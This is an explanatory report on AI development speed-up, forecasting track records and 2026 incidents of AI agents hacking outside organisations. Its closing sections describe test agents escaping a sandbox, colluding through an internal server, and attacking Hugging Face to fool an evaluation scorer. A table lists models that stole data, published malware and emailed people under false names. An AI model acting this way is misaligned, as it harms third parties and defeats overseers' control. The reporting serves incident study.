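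METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap might exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

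METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though it was very unsure of this number. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings may be compatible, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training compute growing any faster.

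In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, if people did 55% of their work 12 times faster and the rest at the old speed, the company would move only about twice as fast.

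Even a doubling was more than some specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR warned that its estimate might be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

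Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He noted METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could increase further.

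### Task length on benchmarks and at work

METR is best known for measuring models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, according to the website Understanding AI. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024 and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, a figure near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

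These figures imply that the time horizon took about six months to double between GPT-4 and o1, and less than four months between o1 and GPT-5. Anthropic describes a similar drop in the doubling time, from seven months to about four. If the trend continued, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks.

A model that fails half the time still needs close supervision. At a success rate of 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon drops to about 4 hours, according to Naam. Even 80% is not very reliable for long projects. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each step right would complete a five-step project without help only about a third of the time.

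Naam argues that the benchmark also greatly exaggerates what AI can do at work. Using data Google and OpenAI published on their own staff's use of AI, Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's results would predict tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three to four times.

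Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than these extrapolations predicted. Even so, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months. The agents were becoming much more useful to a researcher who could check their work, but they were still too unreliable to work unsupervised.

### Freelance projects and Epoch AI's own work

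The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole projects that people have paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 freelance jobs, which had taken people an average of 29 hours each. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and professionals judge whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that the best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the jobs. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%, and on 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af*.

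That is a doubling about every three months, which cannot continue for long because two more doublings would take the score past 100%. The index leaves out conversations with clients and jobs that last for months. AI did best at sound effects, logos, reports and finding data, and it often failed at programming. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but engineers there direct and correct it as it works, whereas a freelance client receives only the finished product.

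The research group Epoch AI has run a test closer to AI research. It gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would an employee's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% in October. In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer ones from the same developers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but that none of the six met the employee standard on any task.

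The models failed every task partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The mistakes on the remaining tasks are more informative. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused the problem. Hong found in November that models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and prefer their own output to better work by people. An automated researcher with these habits might build on its own errors for weeks.

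### Chips, experiments and judgement

Sceptics can draw a good argument from Pachocki's account of scaling. If better algorithms mostly come from having more compute, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon lack the compute to test their ideas. OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, so the record does not show how much the agents contributed.

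In a survey, OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30%. It would have been zero for people who thought only compute mattered, and presumably well above 30% for those who thought compute hardly mattered.

Developers reply that AI can ease the shortage. Faster code allows more experiments to run on the same chips, and Pachocki expects AI to improve the hardware as well. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

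The harder objection is that if progress depends on judgement about which problems to work on, speeding up everything else will achieve little. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that work. Even if it never develops good judgement, each researcher could direct far more work with its help. Anthropic also thinks judgement may be another skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes.

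The first part of this answer is convincing for a limited speed-up, and METR's findings support it. The evidence that judgement will follow is much weaker, since it rests largely on Claude's improvement at correcting researchers' mistakes. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that experts who discussed automated AI research at a workshop also disagreed about where it would lead. Some saw early signs of full automation and a rapid acceleration, while others saw a mundane extension of existing software.

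Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one short of full self-improvement, in which AI does much of the development work while people still set the direction and judge the results. The pace would then depend on how quickly people can make those decisions, and Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

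## How outside forecasters judge the dates

Most forecasters outside the frontier developers expect even AGI to arrive later than the dates Altman gives for superintelligence and Amodei gives for powerful AI. Their forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events. Forecasters who model AI research in detail tend to give dates within a few years of the developers' own, while large panels and surveys of experts tend toward the middle of the century.

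### How to read a forecast

A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen spreads the probability over many years. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The 25th and 75th percentiles are the dates by which that chance reaches 25% and 75%. The further apart those two dates are, the less sure the forecaster is about the timing.

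Suppose a forecaster's 25th percentile for superintelligence is the end of 2028 and their median is the end of 2032. They give a 25% chance to arrival by the end of 2028, another 25% to the four years after that, and 50% to everything later, including never. They think arrival by 2028 is unlikely, but they can still agree with a developer who says it "could" happen by then. They would disagree with a developer who called it "likely" or wrote "we expect" it. A government that accepted the 25% figure would also have good reason to want rules in place by 2028.

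A single outcome can rarely prove a probabilistic forecast wrong. If a forecaster gives superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving by January 2029 and it doesn't, the outcome they thought more likely has occurred. If it does arrive, a one-in-four event has occurred. Judging a forecaster takes many predictions, to check whether about a quarter of the events they gave a 25% chance happened.

The mode, the single most likely year, is easy to confuse with the median. In AI forecasts the mode is usually earlier, because the event could happen only a few years sooner than expected but many decades later. A forecaster might think 2027 more likely than any other year and still see a 70% chance that it happens later.

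### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Millions of people have read it, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast. In the scenario, AI agents fully automate coding and AI research by 2027 and then create ever more capable versions of themselves. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote in a footnote that the scenario showed roughly the timeline they considered most likely, and that their median date for AGI was somewhat later.

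The group's main milestone is now the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported new dates of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Part of the gap between 2027 and these dates existed from the start, because the group's median forecast was always later than its scenario.

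Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizons, and both men now thought the horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he shortened the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% success, from those that take a person three years to those that take one.

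In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group prefers uplift because it is easier to tell what value would correspond to an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

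The table applies the same formula to other values that the group discusses, changing one at a time and counting from mid-August 2026.

| Assumption | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months, closer to the trend in Anthropic's staff surveys | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's figure | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
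| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

How much AI was already helping matters more here than how much an Automated Coder would help, which is a weakness because the present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo estimates it at 2, drawing on a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and on a survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4. METR has since treated polls of Anthropic's staff as very weak evidence.

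All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The group also finds that AI has progressed at about 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

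An Automated Coder would not yet be a superintelligence. In July, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that his median forecast for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In earlier forecasts, he expected superintelligence about a year and a half after the Automated Coder, and Lifland expected it two years after. Adding those gaps to their April medians gives roughly the end of 2029 for Kokotajlo and the middle of 2032 for Lifland. Their group has some of the shortest timelines outside the companies, but both dates are more than a year later than Altman's date of February 2028.

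These dates also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group's *AI 2040* scenario imagines a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040, and gives something like that deal a 5% to 20% chance. A forecast that allowed for such delays would have to be later than the group's published medians, by an amount that depends on politics. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's authors, also thinks the model is overconfident. It gave a nearly 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, which he lowered to 80% to allow for unknown obstacles.

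### Panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts in its first months fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

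Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

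The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and they see a one-in-five chance that it won't. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the typical expert's estimate reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, but they show that the panel is far from expecting superintelligence in 2028.

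The rule for settling the question also affects the date. The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, which might be some time after it is first built. A system that a company kept to itself would not count, so Altman could be right about having AGI inside OpenAI by the end of 2026 without affecting the panel's forecast.

The institute once confused the two kinds of question. An earlier survey asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after a critic pointed out the mistake. The expected share and the probability can be very different. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario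 would also be certain that most of the panel would not.

Surveys of AI researchers give dates similar to the panel's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes physical work, so in one respect it is a higher bar than superintelligence. The review warns that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, and that the wording of a question can change the answers substantially.

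Forecasters recruited in a different way gave much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people by AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations of AI progress. Most of them found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the median in the 2023 survey of researchers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. People with short timelines are probably more likely to read such a newsletter, so this sample may be as unrepresentative as the others.

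| Forecaster | Method | When asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Model and judgement | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | Model and judgement | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox | Judgement | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 |
| AI Digest respondents, in Epoch AI | Open survey of 421 people | For 2025 | High-level machine intelligence | 2030 |
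| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Survey | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |

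All of these forecasts came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

### Who has been right so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, someone would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders predicted would happen in six months would take six to 18 months.

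| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd: AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
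| Most forecasters: AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, median: AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most people's, but even he had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. But his prediction that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

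Todd was assessing his own work, and the review gives a lot of space to benchmarks, where AI has improved fastest. But other reviews found the same tendency. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in 2022 and has since scored 38 of its questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters may have learned from this, since in the 2026 LEAP survey they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median forecast.

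AI progress nearly reached one of the panel's shorter-range forecasts while the survey was still open. In the same survey, experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began.

AI Digest's respondents, whose timelines were much shorter, forecast benchmark scores more accurately. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. They overestimated the score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill (62% forecast, 82% actual). Even this group badly underestimated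 revenue, predicting a combined $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the total was $30.4 billion.

Older surveys did not always predict AI milestones too late. In 2016, 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, twelve of those predictions could later be scored, and six were too early and six too late. The experts had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by the time the predictions were scored, but it had not.

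The website AI Forecast Ledger is much harder on company leaders than Todd is. In September, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted only one of five settled predictions as correct, the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by then. The site picks the most prominent predictions, and five is a small sample. It also grades a prediction that came true a few months late the same as one that was decades off. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, which suggests that Amodei's error was partly about timing.

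Todd's rule would turn the "a couple of years" in Altman's New Delhi speech into two to six years, or a date between February 2028 and February 2032. Kokotajlo's forecasts imply superintelligence by roughly the end of 2029, which is inside that range, and Lifland's imply roughly the middle of 2032, a few months after it. But Todd derived the rule from predictions about the next few months, and it may not hold for a claim about superintelligence.

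### From benchmarks to superintelligence

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups scored about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. One year of benchmark results therefore could not show whose long-range dates were more accurate.

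Forecasters can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about what high scores mean. Lifland has short timelines, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks track progress towards machines that can do everything. Someone with Lifland's view would expect a score of 94% on FrontierMath, but Erdil could accept that score without changing his date.

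Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a well-known mistake in 2016 when he predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that hospitals ordered more scans as AI made them cheaper to interpret. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked talking to people and only interpreted scans. His prediction was much more accurate about the task than about the profession, as there are now about 100 federally approved AI systems for reading scans. Someone who predicts superintelligence from results in mathematics and coding could make the same mistake by assuming that the tasks they know best are typical of other tasks.

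Revenue is better evidence than benchmarks that AI is useful, because customers are paying to use it. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue in both 2025 and 2026, which is evidence against the view that AI is good only at tests. But customers also pay for tools that need constant supervision, so high revenue does not show that AI can work unsupervised.

Most of the forecasts in Todd's review covered only the next few years, and the tests that establish forecasters' reputations cover even shorter periods. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. No one has tested whether this advantage extends to forecasts 20 years ahead.

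AI forecasters have a similar limitation. On 5 September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. Its questions, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict new data centres, had to be settled within months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers still need to find out how much of this skill carries over to other kinds of question. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Altman and Amodei both attached conditions to their forecasts, so an AI system's estimate of whether they are right should carry little weight for now.

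The repeated underestimates are still a reason to suspect that forecasters' longer-range dates are too late as well. Over nine months, the LEAP experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Their 2050 date for AGI is probably too late, but the record gives no reliable way to calculate by how much, since the researchers' estimate for a major mathematical problem was 28 years too late while forecasts about employment were about right.

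### The case for longer timelines

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate steps, and the later ones are slow. A hospital or a bank must change its procedures, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on a new system. Progress on benchmarks speeds up only the first step. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise far above the human level, and they expect people to become more capable by using AI as a tool.

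AI has solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for over a century, but it has not had large effects on output and employment, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Revenue growth fits it less well, because customers took up AI faster than almost anyone had forecast. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what remains uncertain is unpredictable for anyone. The Metaculus Cup results are evidence against this prediction, but they are not decisive. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, but not that they were clearly better.

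Their argument is stronger on the economy than on the developers' central worry. An AI company that automates its own research does not have to wait for hospitals or banks to change. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first when they should automate them last. If he is right, AI could become extremely capable inside a few companies while most workplaces changed little. Slow adoption would then delay many benefits and some harms, but not superintelligence itself. To argue that superintelligence will also be delayed, the sceptics need AI research to have bottlenecks of its own, and the evidence on compute and judgement gives that some support.

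Other sceptics doubted that coding agents would improve fast enough to take over AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other authors did. FutureSearch (2025) cited OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who was asked in October 2025 what was holding agents back and answered, "Actually making it work." According to the AI Futures Project's April update, coding progressed faster over the following months than its authors had expected. Karpathy's point is weaker now but still partly holds, as agents' failures on long tasks show.

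Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that models trained mainly to predict text do not learn how the physical world works, and so cannot reliably plan by working out what their actions would cause. A child learns a great deal about the world from far less text than a language model reads. He thinks human-level AI will need systems that learn to predict events from video and other sensory data, and that making today's models bigger will not be enough.

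The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 do little to weaken LeCun's point about the physical world, because a computer can check each step of a proof, but no such check exists for a plan to run a factory. His argument would also explain why forecasters were so wrong about mathematics and roughly right about the economy.

Kokotajlo replies that people have often predicted deep learning, the method behind today's models, would soon stop improving, and that AI has overcome each barrier they named within a couple of years. He considers the need for huge amounts of data the most serious barrier left, but thinks it matters less for AI research, where a company can generate as much data as it needs by running experiments.

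If Kokotajlo is right about that, LeCun could be right about today's models but wrong about the dates, because automated researchers built with current methods might invent the better design that LeCun says is needed. But they would have to find a new approach, and Epoch AI found in its November tests that models tend to reuse existing ideas.

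## The dangers developers describe and the incidents they cite

The developers' second premise is that very capable AI could escape human control, or that people could use it to do great harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents well short of superintelligence had broken out of a test and hacked another company. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and Amodei cites it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

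### Which developers fear what

OpenAI's leaders warn mostly about loss of control. Amodei warns of this too, along with cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption, and he thinks commercial competition can make all of these worse. Willison (2026) reports that in a statement on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Amodei also warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than the United States.

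Kokotajlo has a similar fear about the companies themselves. In a post quoted by CBS News, he wrote that if they manage to control superintelligence, it will obey "a tiny handful of people". Better alignment would not remove this danger and might increase it, because an obedient system gives its owners more power than an unreliable one.

In the incidents described below, AI agents got into computer systems without permission. These incidents are evidence about loss of control and cyberattacks but have little bearing on bioterrorism or concentrated power.

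### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do before deciding which safeguards the model needs, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal OpenAI server that was connected to the internet.

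Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave notes on the internal server for other agents to read. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

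In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research found a different main motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they inferred from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

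Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security system, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the attack, and on 13 July the company locked out the remaining agents. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose it was. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used an open-weight model on their own computers instead.

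By the time OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since 12 May, and an OpenAI team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. In early July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the internal server. The security team fixed a flaw and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and testing then resumed.

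The damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and stole credentials. They also obtained some private data and copied part of it into a public dataset, and they used four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and notify law enforcement. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

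Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They could not question the research model directly, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. They warn that this model may have made the agents look better than they were.

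### Incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab* that Meta confirmed a similar case in August, also in a test that Irregular conducted.

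Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of such incidents, adds cases involving Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Google knew about its case in July but disclosed it only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

| Agents | Task | Access to the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic | Hacking test | Left open by mistake | Took data from a real company in four runs, and continued after recognising it was real |
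| Claude Mythos 5, in Anthropic | Hacking test | Left open by mistake | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, having reasoned that it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic research model, in Anthropic | Hacking test | Left open by mistake | Broke into one company, then stopped after concluding it was real |
| Meta's Muse Spark, in Willison | Hacking test | Left open by mistake | Exploited a flaw in another company's system |
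| Google's Gemini, in Willison | Hacking test | Not stated | Broke into three companies, stopping each time it found the target was real |
| Mostly Mythos 5, tested by the AI Security Institute, in Willison | Hacking test | Allowed on purpose | Took unsanctioned action in 19 cases, including emailing people under false names |

OpenAI's agents also broke rules when nobody had asked them to hack anything. In June, an agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. OpenAI found no evidence the agent had reached patient records, and said its models had been trying to look up answers. According to Willison, other OpenAI agents working on web research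 spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis.

### Could the next swarm take over the internet?

Amodei argued in September that a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI improved. Global output is roughly $300 billion a day, so the loss would be comparable to a day or more of it. Amodei gives no probability and does not explain how he arrived at the date or the cost.

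His argument starts from how misaligned OpenAI's agents were. He calls them a "fanatically devoted collective", which fits much of the evidence but exaggerates how united they were. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One held back for this reason, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". But some agents refused to take part, one tried to stop a transfer of private data, and others got in each other's way.

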